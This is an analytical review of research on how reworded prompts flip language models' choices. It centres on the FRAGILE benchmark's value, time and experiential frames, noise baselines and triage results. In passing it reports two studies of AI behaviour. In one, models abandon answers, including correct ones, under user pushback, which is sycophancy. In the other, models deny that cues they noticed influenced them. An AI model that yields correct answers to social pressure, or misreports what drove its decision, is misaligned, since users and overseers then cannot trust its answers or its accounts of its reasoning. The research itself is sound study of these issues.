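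Subtracting the paraphrase baseline is only a rough correction, however. Mistral flips in 4.5 percent of role conflicts under experiential frames but in 23.2 percent under paraphrases. Both figures include sampling noise, so the noise is probably not much above 4.5 percent, and most of the paraphrase flips must be reactions to the new wording. The paraphrases may also change more text than the frames do, since an experiential frame rewrites only one option. In that case the baseline is too high and the subtraction understates the frame's effect.

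The right baseline depends on the question. To support a claim about framing, a study has to compare the frame with paraphrases, which shows whether the frame does more than ordinary rewording. Comparing it with repeats of the same prompt shows whether changing the text has any effect. This also matters to people who rely on the model's decision, because a decision that depends on a translator's choice of words is no better than one that depends on a frame.

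### The 28.6 percent headline

The abstract of *Framing Matters* gives an average flip rate of 28.6 percent, which is the same as Llama's overall rate. Mistral's rate is 21.9 percent and Qwen's is 32.3 percent, so the unweighted mean of the three models is 27.6 percent. The abstract probably gives Llama's result as the average.

An error of one point hardly matters compared with the fact that the headline figure is a raw rate, with no baseline subtracted. The nine framed rates in the table average 28.3 percent (slightly more than 27.6, presumably because the overall figures weight the frames by number of cases), and the nine paraphrase baselines average 18.2 percent. The difference is only about 10 points, so nearly two-thirds of the headline rate also appears without any added frame.

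### Do framed flips come with larger shifts?

Hwang and colleagues also report that flips with a large shift in probability (an L1 distance of at least 0.3) are consistently more common under frames than under paraphrases, which they take as further evidence that framing is more than noise.

This holds for all nine averages but not for every field. In 6 of the 36 combinations of model, frame and field, large-shift flips are less common under the frame, although two of the six gaps are under half a point. The comparison also partly repeats the flip rate, because a condition with more flips will usually have more large-shift flips as well. A fairer test is to ask what share of the flips come with a large shift:

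| Frame | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 76% (paraphrase 22%) | 96% (paraphrase 80%) | 77% (paraphrase 83%) |
| Time | 66% (paraphrase 12%) | 94% (paraphrase 72%) | 57% (paraphrase 79%) |
| Experiential | 53% (paraphrase 5%) | 95% (paraphrase 54%) | 94% (paraphrase 72%) |

The argument holds for Llama and Mistral. Llama's framed shares drop to 52, 35 and 22 percent when calculated with the figures from the main comparison of methods, but they stay above the paraphrase shares. The argument fails for Qwen under value and time frames, where framed flips are less likely than paraphrase flips to involve a large shift. Qwen also flips more than the other models under those two frames.

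Whether a large shift rules out noise depends on how Hwang and colleagues measured the shift. If they used the share of the ten samples that gave each answer, even the smallest flip without a tie, from 6–4 to 4–6, counts as large. An undecided model would then produce large shifts by chance. If they used the model's own probabilities for the next token, repeating a prompt would barely change them, and a large shift would show a real reaction to the text. In that case, the experiential frames have some effect, because their flips are more decisive than those from paraphrases, even though they flip no more cases.

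### Flips near the decision boundary

Noise is only one reason flips cluster in close calls. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) studied how models respond when a user disagrees with them. They gave eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 240 short moral stories and asked for a verdict on each story 21 times to see how settled each model was. Then they replayed a conversation containing one of the model's own answers and added a line of pushback, such as a user saying they were fairly confident of the opposite verdict. The control was the same conversation without that line. The effect of the pushback is the flip rate with the line minus the flip rate without it.

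Huang and Zhang treated a story as near the model's decision boundary if at least 4 of the 21 answers went against the majority. Averaged over ten of the models, the effect of the opposing opinion was about 40 points larger on these stories than on stories where all 21 answers agreed. The control had already removed the ordinary instability, so the opposing opinion does have more influence on stories near the boundary.

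A simple calculation suggests that the same should happen with frames. Suppose a frame lowers the probability of whichever option won the first vote by ten points. This raises the flip rate from 47 to 70 percent for a model at 55 percent, and from 0.2 to 2 percent for a model at 90 percent. The same ten-point drop therefore produces 23 extra flips per hundred in the first case and about 2 in the second.

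It would be wrong to conclude that only close calls matter. Stories with 21 identical answers made up between 175 and 223 of the 240, depending on the model, and they contributed between 53 and 61 percent of the total effect in the three models that the opinion moved most. Claude Sonnet 5 shifted by 92 points on its ten near-boundary stories, but it also shifted by 17.5 points on the stories it had seemed certain about. (Ten stories are few, and 21 identical answers can't prove certainty, since a model might still give the other verdict up to 13 percent of the time.)

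A model's overall score for framing effects depends on the benchmark's mix of close calls and settled cases. If a hypothetical model had an effect of 50 points on close calls and 10 points on settled cases, its average effect would be about 17 points on a benchmark with 40 close calls and 200 settled cases. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, the average would be 30 points, even though the model is no easier to influence.

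These effect sizes don't carry over to FRAGILE, because pushback is open social pressure and Huang and Zhang tested much stronger models than Llama-3.1-8B. Those models could also see their earlier answer in the conversation, which made them more likely to repeat it than if they had answered afresh. A framed prompt in FRAGILE doesn't include the model's earlier answer, so its first vote doesn't influence the second, and the noise is as high as the arithmetic above implies.

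Another of their findings does apply to FRAGILE. When Huang and Zhang replayed an answer that the model rarely gave, nine of ten models returned to their usual answer much more often under pushback, almost regardless of what the user said. In FRAGILE, such a return can look like an effect of the frame. A model at 55 percent for A will still vote B the first time in 38 percent of cases. If the frame then favors A and the model returns to A, which it slightly preferred all along, the benchmark counts a flip caused by the frame.

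The study also gives a reason not to summarize each model with a single score. GPT-5 mini moved by 38 points when the user stated an opposing opinion but by only 5 when the user just said the answer seemed wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 points in the first case and 22 in the second. Across the ten models, the two kinds of pushback produced almost unrelated rankings. Value, time and experiential frames could differ in the same way, so an average over all three may be a poor guide to a model's response to any one of them.

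### What to report with a flip rate

Huang and Zhang recommend publishing a flip rate together with the type of pressure, the answer format, a matched control and a breakdown by closeness to the boundary. For framing, a sound report would contain:

- the flip rates for exact repeats and for paraphrases, on the same cases and with the same number of samples, and a margin of error for the difference from the framed rate;
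- the number of flips toward and away from the option that the frame favors, using frames assigned without regard to the model's first answer;
- separate results for cases where the model was settled and cases where it was close to undecided (FRAGILE's ten base samples would already allow a rough split);
- separate results for each type of frame and each source of cases, with the number of cases behind every percentage;
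- the answer format, the temperature, the treatment of ties and the way the swapped copies enter the count.

Where a case has a right answer, the report should also separate corrections from new mistakes, as Huang and Zhang did with arithmetic problems. When a user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers far more often than right ones, often after redoing the calculation, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

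## What does value-laden wording do to a model's choice?

Value frames have the largest effect in FRAGILE, averaging 15 to 26 points above the paraphrase baseline. This may be because the models have no firm ranking of values, so they choose according to whichever value stands out in the text. It may also be because value frames rewrite the whole situation, while the other frames mostly reword the options.

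### Schwartz's ten values

Shalom Schwartz, a social psychologist, treats a value as a goal that guides a person's choices across many situations. His 1992 theory, which he tested in 20 countries, distinguishes ten values by the motive behind each.

| Value | Goal |
|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Achievement | Personal success by the standards of one's society |
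| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
| Self-direction | Independent thought and action |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion |
| Conformity | Holding back from acts that would upset others or break social norms |
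| Security | Safety and stability for oneself, one's relationships and society |

Schwartz arranges the values in a circle that follows the order of the table, with security, in the bottom row, next to power, in the top row. Adjacent values are compatible, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict, as self-direction does with conformity. According to the theory, people in all cultures recognize the ten values but rank them differently, and the ranking matters when two values conflict. For example, someone who ranks security above self-direction will accept a curfew more readily than someone with the opposite ranking.

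A model with stable value priorities would make the same choice when the same conflict was worded differently. For example, if it ranked security above self-direction, it would keep choosing the safer option.

### From a value to a retelling

Each value frame uses a perspective that makes one option look defensible. In the clinic case, the nurse can hold the vaccination session or visit the old man. A model might support the visit by writing that a nurse should look after a patient who depends on her (benevolence), or support the session by writing that everyone's health counts equally (universalism).

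For each perspective, the model also writes a decision principle and a note on what deserves attention. Hwang and colleagues give these to the model that rewrites the situation. The rewriting model therefore works from an argument for the rejected option, though it may not state that argument.

The same value can support either option. In the clinic case, security could support the session, which prevents an outbreak, or the visit, which may prevent a stroke. If a model changes its choice after a security frame, the frame may only have changed which danger influences the choice, without increasing the weight given to security.

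FRAGILE also contains about nine value rewrites per case, compared with about two vivid ones. If Hwang and colleagues showed each model the most noticeable rewrite, they had more value rewrites to choose from.

### Results in the four fields

The flip rates range from 33 to 58 percent, before any correction for noise or paraphrasing.

| Field | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 38.0% | 33.4% | 42.6% |
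| Medical triage | 58.0% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Supreme Court cases | 39.9% | 41.5% | 49.2% |
| Role conflicts | 40.2% | 35.2% | 55.2% |

Every model flips its choice in at least a third of cases in every field, so the effect doesn't depend on one dataset. Llama and Mistral flip most in triage, while Qwen flips most in role conflicts.

The triage figures are the least certain. They leave out the TRIAGE patient notes, and all three are whole numbers, as they would be if each came from 100 cases. The paraphrase rates for the same field (26.4, 28.3 and 34.0 percent) match 14, 15 and 18 flips out of 53. If the samples were that small, Llama's 58 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points. It is 32 points above Llama's paraphrase rate, and that difference has a margin of about 15 points, so it is probably real. Qwen's difference is only 11 points, which could be chance.

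The average for moral dilemmas also combines cases from two sources, GGB and UniBench. Hwang and colleagues report them separately for three other small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Ministral-8B and Qwen3-4B). Value frames flip the models' choices in 42 to 56 percent of the GGB cases, which come from the questionnaire about utilitarianism, but in only 22 to 29 percent of the UniBench cases. A benchmark with a larger share of UniBench cases would therefore show a lower flip rate for the same models.

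### Weak priorities or a larger rewrite?

Many FRAGILE cases set one reasonable consideration against another. If a model has no firm ranking of the two, a small change in emphasis could affect which one it favors. Hwang and colleagues lean toward this explanation. They point out that value anchoring, a prompt that tells a model to rely on its core values, reduces flips. But the same prompt also tells the model to disregard urgency, vividness and emotional pull, and the improvement may come from that instruction.

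The other explanation is that value frames change more than emphasis. The model that graded the rewrites gave value frames an average of 4.44 out of 5 for keeping the original facts, compared with 4.95 for time frames and 4.92 for experiential ones. Since a text needs at least a 3 to pass, between 28 and 56 percent of the value rewrites must have scored below 5, compared with 3 to 6 percent for time frames and 4 to 8 percent for experiential ones. A score of 4 allows one altered peripheral detail, so value rewrites seem to alter details several times as often. They also scored lowest on avoiding open advocacy, and the human graders ranked them last on both criteria too.

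But the amount of rewriting can't be the whole explanation. Hwang and colleagues paraphrased the situation for the value frames and the options for the other two. Paraphrasing the situation flipped the decision in 18 to 22 percent of cases, about the same as the 16 to 23 percent for paraphrased options in the time-frame comparison, so rewording a situation is not especially disruptive in itself. However, back-translation tends to follow the original sentence by sentence, while a value rewrite can change what comes first. Rewording an option can also have a large effect, since time frames flip more than half of the triage decisions.

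How noticeable the frame is also seems to matter little. Experiential frames have the highest average salience score, 4.60 against 4.42 for value frames, but they cause the fewest flips.

A further test could reverse the frames in the same cases, so that each rewrite supports the model's first choice. This would change only the value and keep the amount of rewriting constant. Hwang and colleagues already have the texts for this test, because their method produces value rewrites for each option.

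### One sentence in favor of a value

Blandfort and colleagues came closer to this test because they pushed models toward each option in turn and usually added only one sentence. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 235B, with and without reasoning (working through intermediate steps before answering). The everyday dilemmas came from the DailyDilemmas dataset, in which each option serves a main value that its text does not name. Each added cue favored the value behind one of the two options.

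The seven kinds of cue included a user's preference, an emotional appeal, a survey and a claim about what a thoughtful assistant would favor. Single sentences in the user's message shifted the share of answers for one option by 15.4 percentage points on average. Only 0.2 percent of the statistically significant shifts went in the opposite direction from the cue.

Blandfort and colleagues found that the model was significantly easier to steer toward one value than toward the other in 18.5 percent of the conditions. They found no clear difference in the rest. This is what one would expect if models can be steered either way, but failing to detect a difference doesn't prove there is none.

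A strong initial preference did little to stop a cue from changing a model's choice. On the everyday dilemmas, models with stronger preferences were easier to push away from them than further toward them (a correlation of −0.36). This would happen if the cue partly replaced the model's preference. Suppose a model picks one option 80 percent of the time, and a cue favoring either option makes it pick that option 90 percent of the time. The supporting cue then moves it by 10 percentage points and the opposing cue by 70. In the life-saving test, however, the correlation was positive (0.26).

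These results weaken the explanation based on rewrite size, because adding one sentence is enough to change which value the model chooses. But a sentence about what the user wants also gives the model a reason to comply, whereas a value frame contains no request. The models may have deferred to the user without changing how they weighed the values.

### Backfires and reasoning

Cues that favor a group of people have less consistent effects than cues that favor a value. In the life-saving test, models chose between two groups of one to ten people that differed in gender, age, wealth, handedness or nationality. When the models answered without reasoning, about three-quarters of the significant shifts in GPT-5.2's choices went against the cue, while DeepSeek's almost never did. Cues presented as survey results or hearsay backfired most often.

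When a model already had a clear preference, a push away from it backfired in 26 percent of the significant effects, compared with 13 percent for a push toward it. FRAGILE's frames always push away from the model's first choice, the direction in which backfires seem to be more common.

Blandfort and colleagues also ran a small pilot with GPT-5.2 in more realistic settings. In one, the model had to decide which patients to treat first after a mass-casualty incident: those who came by private ambulance from a wealthy area or those who came on foot from a bus terminal. With no cue, it chose the ambulance patients 53 percent of the time. When told that the chief of emergency medicine preferred the ambulance patients, it chose them 12 percent of the time. When told that the chief preferred the patients from the bus terminal, it chose the ambulance patients 19 percent of the time. Both cues moved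 the model toward the apparently poorer patients, as if it had a priority that did not show in its answers to the neutral prompt.

The visa scenario had a different result. Without a note about past practice, GPT-5.2 chose applicants affiliated with a Christian parish council over applicants from an Islamic center 89 percent of the time. A note that the office had usually put the Islamic center first raised this to 98 percent, and a note that it had usually put the parish first lowered it to 11 percent. Each note moved the model away from the group the office had favored, so it can't have been following a fixed preference for either group. It may have been resisting religious favoritism, although choosing the parish applicants 98 percent of the time also favors one religion.

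When a cue backfired on reasoning models, their written reasoning often mentioned fairness or discrimination. But their accounts may not be reliable. Blandfort and colleagues asked models in a follow-up question whether anything in the prompt was meant to influence them. In 78 percent of cases with a significant backfire, the models identified the cue but denied that it had affected them.

Reasoning changed which cues influenced the models' choices. In the life-saving test, it reduced the effect of user preferences, emotional appeals and role-play by 65 percent on average. But it more than tripled the effect of three worked examples in which the smaller group was saved, because models treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule. In the stereotype test, reasoning also increased the effect of the examples, and it made three of four models easier to steer overall.

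It is unclear how reasoning would change the effect of value frames on a model's choice. A model can discount a user's stated preference because it recognizes the preference as pressure, but a value frame looks like an ordinary description, so the model may not discount it.

### Retelling everyday conflicts

Models also change their verdicts when a retelling doesn't promote a particular value. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One model rewrote each post in eleven ways. Four other models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B) then chose one of five verdicts: the narrator was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed.

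| Change to the post | Example | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Change a trivial detail | A conversation takes place over breakfast | 6.9% |
| Remove a sentence | The narrator's height and weight disappear | 7.9% |
| Add an irrelevant detail | The weather was unusually warm | 8.1% |
| Add a cue about blame | Friends say that the narrator overreacted | 9.1–12.1% |
| Keep the first person but drop the forum's vocabulary | The post ends with "Am I at fault?" | 21.3% |
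| Retell the story in the third person | The narrator becomes "the main person" | 27.3% |

Even when the post was unchanged, the models contradicted their own answers in 4 to 13 percent of cases, so the first three changes had no clear effect. The cues about blame added only a little, and some backfired. In one post, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody, but when the post ended instead with a statement that he had done nothing wrong, three blamed him.

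The two changes in point of view had much larger effects, with an average flip rate of 24.3 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for noise. Like value frames, they involve rewriting the whole text, but they aren't meant to favor either side. This supports the idea that a full rewrite can change decisions even when it doesn't promote a value.

However, van Nuenen and Sachdeva may have changed the instructions as well as the story. They say in one place that each format had its own evaluation prompt, and in another that the instructions were identical. Changing the instructions can affect verdicts as much as changing the narrator. On unaltered posts, asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8 percent of verdicts, and moving the same instructions to the system message, which sets a model's general behavior, changed 22.5 percent.

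Dropping the forum's vocabulary may also remove a hint about the expected answer, because the forum's verdicts tend to favor the narrator. A new point of view can affect the moral question itself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that it may change how intentional an act seems or how close the reader feels to the people involved.

The largest change came from removing the instructions. When the models saw only the post, they gave free-form advice, and the verdicts inferred from it differed from the original verdicts in 55 percent of cases. The share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent. FRAGILE's one-word answers could also differ from the advice the same models would give in conversation.

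Models that reason before answering weren't clearly steadier. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four of them on a smaller sample and found an overall flip rate of 19.4 percent.

How often verdicts flipped depended heavily on the original verdict. Verdicts that blamed the other party flipped 8.9 percent of the time, compared with 29.8 percent for those that blamed the narrator. Verdicts that blamed both sides or neither flipped about half the time, although van Nuenen and Sachdeva also give a lower figure, 30.2 percent, for those that blamed neither.

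### Do models have stable value priorities?

The argument against models having stable priorities is that their choices change so easily. Value frames overturn 36 to 47 percent of first choices on average, and a single sentence can steer models toward either of two values. If a model ranks security above self-direction under one wording and below it under another, it makes little sense to call either ranking its own.

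Most choices survive reframing, which supports the view that models have stable priorities. More than half of the first choices in FRAGILE hold up against frames designed to overturn them, as do most verdicts that blame one party in the Reddit posts. When a cue backfires, the model may be following a principle, such as refusing to discriminate, that it applies whichever side the cue favors. People with firm values also struggle when two of those values are nearly balanced, and we don't conclude from this that they lack priorities.

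A flip rate alone can't show whether a model ranks values consistently. Two models could each flip their choice in 40 percent of cases. The first might flip at random, whatever value the frame stresses. The second might flip in every case where the frame stresses benevolence or universalism, and in no others. That model's ranking is stable, and the frame only affects whether the model takes other people's welfare into account.

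The evidence so far suggests that when two values are closely matched, the wording often decides which one a model favors. It doesn't show that models lack priorities in clearer conflicts. Blandfort and colleagues are similarly cautious and describe their test as a probe of choices, not a measurement of a model's values. Hwang and colleagues report flips by field, but because FRAGILE labels every value frame with its value, they could also count flips by value. That would show whether the same few values repeatedly flip each model's choices.

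## What do urgency and time horizon do to a model's choice?

On average, time frames flip fewer choices than value frames in FRAGILE, but in medical triage they flip the most. Triage is also the field where urgency determines the right answer, so a large part of this effect may not be due to framing.

### Three meanings of temporal framing

Researchers use "temporal framing" and similar terms for three different things. The first is a deadline for making the decision. The nurse in the clinic case, for example, might have only two minutes to choose between running the vaccination session and visiting the old man. The second is how soon an option's consequences arrive, as when the visit controls the man's blood pressure "right now" while the session protects the pupils "in the long run". The third is a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as £100 today or £120 in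 25 weeks.

FRAGILE tests only the nearness of consequences. A deadline adds a new fact that can be a good reason to choose differently. When a model chooses between rewards, the delay is part of what each option offers. Results for deadlines or delayed rewards therefore can't confirm FRAGILE's results, although all three involve time.

### Risks per day and risks per year

FRAGILE's time frames are based on a human study of risk judgments. In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) asked 46 students to read an article about mononucleosis, an infection spread through kissing. The article described cases as occurring either every day or every year. On a scale from 0 to 100, students who read "every day" rated their own risk at 22.0 on average, compared with 4.9 for those who read "every year". Their estimates of the average student's risk differed much less, at 25.9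 and 21.3. The yearly wording seems to have let students think of the infection as a problem for other people.

In a second study, with 64 students and an article about cell phone radiation, the averages were 67.9 and 25.6. Chandran and Menon explain the difference with construal-level theory. A day seems closer than a year, so the risk feels more concrete.

The effect reversed when the outcome was good. In a third study, 153 students read an article that described people either getting heart disease or avoiding it. Daily wording raised their estimates of their own risk from 41.6 to 55.5 when the article was about getting the disease, but lowered them from 41.6 to 33.6 when it was about avoiding it.

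Chandran and Menon left the number of cases out of the articles to isolate the effect of the wording. But a significant number of cases every day adds up to far more than a significant number every year, so readers who noticed this had a good reason to see the daily risk as higher. The third study also compared "tomorrow" with "a year from now", which is less open to this objection, and the results were similar.

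The reversal matters for FRAGILE because its options often combine a benefit with a drawback. One option in the moral dilemmas spends public money on food, shelter and healthcare but may damage relations with campaign donors. The long-term version delays both effects. Near-term wording is supposed to make an option more attractive, but here it would presumably bring the drawback closer along with the benefit.

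### Flip rates by field

The flip rates that Hwang and colleagues report for time frames vary widely by field. The paraphrase baseline is in brackets.

| Field | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 11.5% (15.5%) | 9.9% (13.2%) | 26.1% (13.3%) |
| Medical triage | 78.8% (42.2%) | 56.0% (12.5%) | 55.2% (23.5%) |
| Supreme Court cases | 23.6% (21.0%) | 23.1% (18.2%) | 27.2% (19.8%) |
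| Role conflicts | 23.0% (22.2%) | 14.5% (22.2%) | 53.2% (29.0%) |

When triage is excluded, the effect disappears for two of the three models. On average across the other three fields, time frames flip Llama's choices 0.2 points less often than paraphrases do, and Mistral's 2 points less often. They still flip Qwen's about 15 points more often.

Five other models show the same concentration. All their triage cases with time frames come from TRIAGE.

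| Model | Flip rate on TRIAGE | Highest flip rate on any other source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77.0% | 19.2% (Supreme Court) |
| Ministral-8B | 77.5% | 28.5% (role conflicts) |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.3% | 26.9% (Supreme Court) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.0% | 14.8% (Supreme Court) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 66.8% | 30.0% (role conflicts) |

Noise alone can flip at most half of a model's choices on average, but all eight models flip in more than half of the TRIAGE cases. Qwen2.5-7B is only just above this limit, at 55 percent. The flip rates of the other seven leave little doubt that the wording shifts models' choices toward the patient it favors.

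### Why triage stands out

In FRAGILE's version of TRIAGE, the correct choice is the most urgent patient. The cases derive from START, a protocol for sorting casualties whose categories include "immediate", for patients who need treatment at once, and "delayed", for those who can wait. One of FRAGILE's near-term markers is the word "immediately".

In triage, a time frame can look like medical evidence. Suppose a model has to choose between treating a man with a crushed leg and a woman with a burned arm, and it picks the man. The frame might then describe the woman as someone to treat immediately and the man as someone whose treatment will help over time. In most fields this would only change the emphasis, but in triage how soon a patient needs help decides who is treated first, so a model that switches to the woman may be using the new information sensibly.

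FRAGILE's quality filter would not catch this problem, because Hwang and colleagues told the grading model to treat shifts in time as framing choices, not changes of fact, and to penalize only invented or omitted facts.

The confound doesn't justify every flip. If the rest of the description identifies the right patient, a word like "immediately" shouldn't outweigh a patient's breathing or pulse. But the small models in FRAGILE seem to make little use of these details. Under time frames, Llama picks the right patient in 49.8 percent of cases, Mistral in 45.8 percent and Qwen in 50.0 percent, which is no better than guessing between two patients.

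Llama's paraphrase baseline also suggests that it was guessing. Paraphrasing flips 42.2 percent of its triage choices, nearly always with only a small shift in probability, so a word that sounds like a diagnosis can easily change its choice. For Mistral, however, paraphrasing flips only 12.5 percent of choices while framing flips 56.0 percent, so the frames also change choices that ordinary rewording does not.

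If the accuracy and flip figures cover the same cases, they also imply that many of Llama's flips corrected a mistake. Llama flips in 78.8% of framed cases and ends with the wrong patient in 50.2%. Even if every wrong answer came from a flip, Llama must have flipped to the right patient in at least 28.6% of cases, which is more than a third of its flips.

In a test with three patients instead of two, time frames flipped 83.6 percent of Llama's choices. Hwang and colleagues describe most of these flips as moves toward higher-ranked patients, and conclude that the wording makes the model overweight urgency "regardless of clinical merit". But if the ranking is by urgency, as their discussion implies, these moves were toward patients who needed help sooner. *Framing Matters* also uses its label for these flips in two senses, so Hwang and colleagues may have counted large shifts rather than moves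 toward higher-ranked patients.

A better test would attach the urgent wording to the right patient in half the cases and to the wrong one in the other half. A model that weighs the wording against other clues should follow it mostly when the medical details are unclear, while a model that reacts only to the wording would follow it in every case. More capable models might do better on this test, since Kirch and colleagues found that they generally did better on the original TRIAGE task.

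### Urgency outside triage

Role conflicts offer a partial check, because urgency determines the right answer there too. If urgent wording works as evidence, it should also flip many choices in this field. It flips 53.2 percent of Qwen's role-conflict choices, but does not flip many of Llama's or Mistral's. One reason may be that the role-conflict prompts list an obligation level, which seems to give the real urgency as a number. Qwen may give the wording more weight than this number. Its accuracy on framed role conflicts is 54.9 percent, compared with 64.7 percent for Llama and 62.8 percent for Mistral.

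Outside triage, most of Qwen's extra flips under time frames involve small shifts in probability. In moral dilemmas, flips with large shifts are about as common under time frames (8.2 percent of cases) as under paraphrases (8.6 percent), so the whole increase comes from small shifts. Supreme Court cases show the same pattern. In role conflicts, large shifts account for only 8 of the 24 extra points. The time frames seem mainly to change choices Qwen was already nearly undecided about.

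Llama, by contrast, flips about as often under time frames as under paraphrases, but more of its flips under time frames involve a large shift. In Supreme Court cases, 17.4 percent of its choices flip with a large shift under time frames, compared with 5.2 percent under paraphrases. This is some evidence that the wording affects Llama outside triage, and Hwang and colleagues also found traces of urgency in the models' internal activity. But the results don't show that urgent wording generally overturns decisions, because outside triage only Qwen clearly flips more often under time frames than under paraphrases.

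### Deadlines on the decider

*When Algorithms Meet Ethics* (Westover, 2026) tested urgency as one of six factors in models' business decisions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each read 5,000 invented cases from 15 industries and recommended whether the organization should go ahead with an ethically questionable plan. The cases varied in how urgent the decision was, how scarce resources were, how severe the outcome would be, how fair and how transparent the process was, and how much power the people affected had. Westover registered the hypotheses in advance and analyzed 14,306 of the 15,000 responses.

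Westover found that high urgency, scarce resources, unfair procedures and low transparency together shifted support for the questionable plan by 24 to 28 percentage points. The three factors Westover singled out did not include urgency. Scarce resources raised support by 12.0 points, while severe outcomes lowered it by 11.3 and fair procedures by 10.1. If the effects add up from the same baseline, scarcity and procedure account for 22 of the 24 to 28 points, which leaves 2 to 6 for urgency and transparency together.

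The study warrants caution because it is a preprint without peer review and its three models date from 2024. Westover also compares the results with effects of 22 points in the disease problem and 18 points in the lung cancer study, but appears to have misread these figures. Each is the percentage of people who chose one option under one wording. The changes between wordings were 50 and 26 points, so Westover's individual effects are much smaller than the classic ones.

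Some of these factors are also facts about the case. A company that is short of money, or that must act by Friday, may have good reasons to decide differently. In that case, a change in the model's recommendation is not a framing effect, even if the reasons are not good enough to justify the plan.

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), pairs of models negotiated under a time limit. Some received a numerical countdown, while others received a short reminder at every turn that the deadline was approaching and that they should act with urgency. The reminder did not include the time left, but models that received it responded more strongly to the deadline than models that received the countdown. This is evidence from outside medicine that urgent wording affects what models do, although the wording here was an instruction rather than a description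 of an option.

Urgency can also change how a model answers without changing its decision. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) found that nearly all models wrote shorter answers to science and math questions when the prompt was urgent than when it was normal. FRAGILE can't detect this kind of change because it limits every answer to one token.

### Smaller rewards sooner or larger rewards later

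Economists call a choice between rewards at different times an intertemporal choice. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how to model one. Each option has a reward r and a delay t, and its value is

V = λ(t) × r

where λ(t) is a discount, the share of its value that a reward keeps after a delay of t. The chooser takes the option with the higher value.

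Two kinds of discount are common in this research. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same percentage of its value each period, so λ(t) = d^t, where d is the share left after one period. Under hyperbolic discounting, the percentage lost each period starts high and then falls, as in λ(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means less patience. The table compares the two for a choice between £100 and £120 a week later, with d = 0.8 and k = 0.5 per week.

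| When the rewards arrive | Exponential: value of £100 and £120 | Hyperbolic: value of £100 and £120 |
|---|---|---|
| Today or in 1 week | 100 and 96 | 100 and 80 |
| In 10 weeks or in 11 weeks | 10.7 and 10.3 | 16.7 and 18.5 |

The exponential chooser prefers £100 in both rows. The hyperbolic chooser plans to wait for £120 when both rewards are far away, but takes £100 when it is available immediately. People often reverse their preferences like this.

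*Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports that models share three human biases in choices between sooner and later outcomes. Under the magnitude effect, larger sums make the chooser more patient. Under the sign effect, the chooser discounts gains and losses differently. The hidden-zero effect is a shift in preference when an option also mentions a reward of zero. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) illustrates this last effect with a person who is indifferent between £100 today and £120 in 25 weeks. If the first option instead reads "£100 today and £0 in 25 weeks", people tend to prefer the £120. Adding "£0 today" to the later option has no such effect.

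Only the hidden-zero effect is a framing effect in the strict sense, because the added zero does not change what the person receives. This makes it equivalence framing, unlike FRAGILE's time frames. The magnitude effect involves different sums, and the sign effect involves gains versus losses, so in both cases the options themselves change.

Unlike people, the models discounted exponentially and didn't show a bias called the decimal effect. *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* treats these differences as evidence that the models weren't simply repeating published findings from their training data, and proposes that their biases come from associations between words. In the models' embeddings, which represent meanings as lists of numbers, large sums of money lie closer to words about delay and the future. This explanation is plausible, but the correlation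 doesn't prove that these associations drive the choices.

Models have learned the published findings, however. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose between a shrinking reward in one week and 20 cents in four weeks. It switched to the later reward when the earlier one fell to 16 cents. When asked to explain, it described its choice as reflecting a common human pattern and named hyperbolic discounting.

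Exponential discounting also doesn't seem to hold for models in general. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gave models a choice between a smaller reward sooner and a larger reward of $25, $55 or $85 later. A consistent chooser should wait more often as the extra money increases and less often as the delay grows. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, didn't follow this pattern. No single discount rate fits such a model's choices, so it makes little sense to describe it as patient or impatient.

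The language of the prompt may matter too. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) compared languages that usually mark the future with a special verb form, like "will" in English, to languages that mark it less strictly. GPT's choices were more patient in the less strict languages. A higher discount rate means less patience, and in one test the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT's rate was 1.715 to 1.948 in the less strict languages and 1.948 to 2.210 in the stricter ones.

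## Which frames shift decisions most, and in which models?

In FRAGILE, value frames flip the most choices, followed by time frames and then experiential frames. This order holds in eight of the nine models that Hwang and colleagues tested. The exception is the only large model, whose results probably contain an error.

| Model | Value | Time | Experiential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three main models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B) | 41.1% | 30.4% | 13.3% |
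| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.9% | 25.9% | 15.5% |
| Ministral-8B | 42.7% | 31.9% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.1% | 24.0% | 11.5% |
| Average of these three smaller models | 38.6% | 27.3% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 30.5% | 18.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.6% | 31.5% | 15.8% |
| Average of these two closed models | 35.6% | 25.2% | 11.6% |

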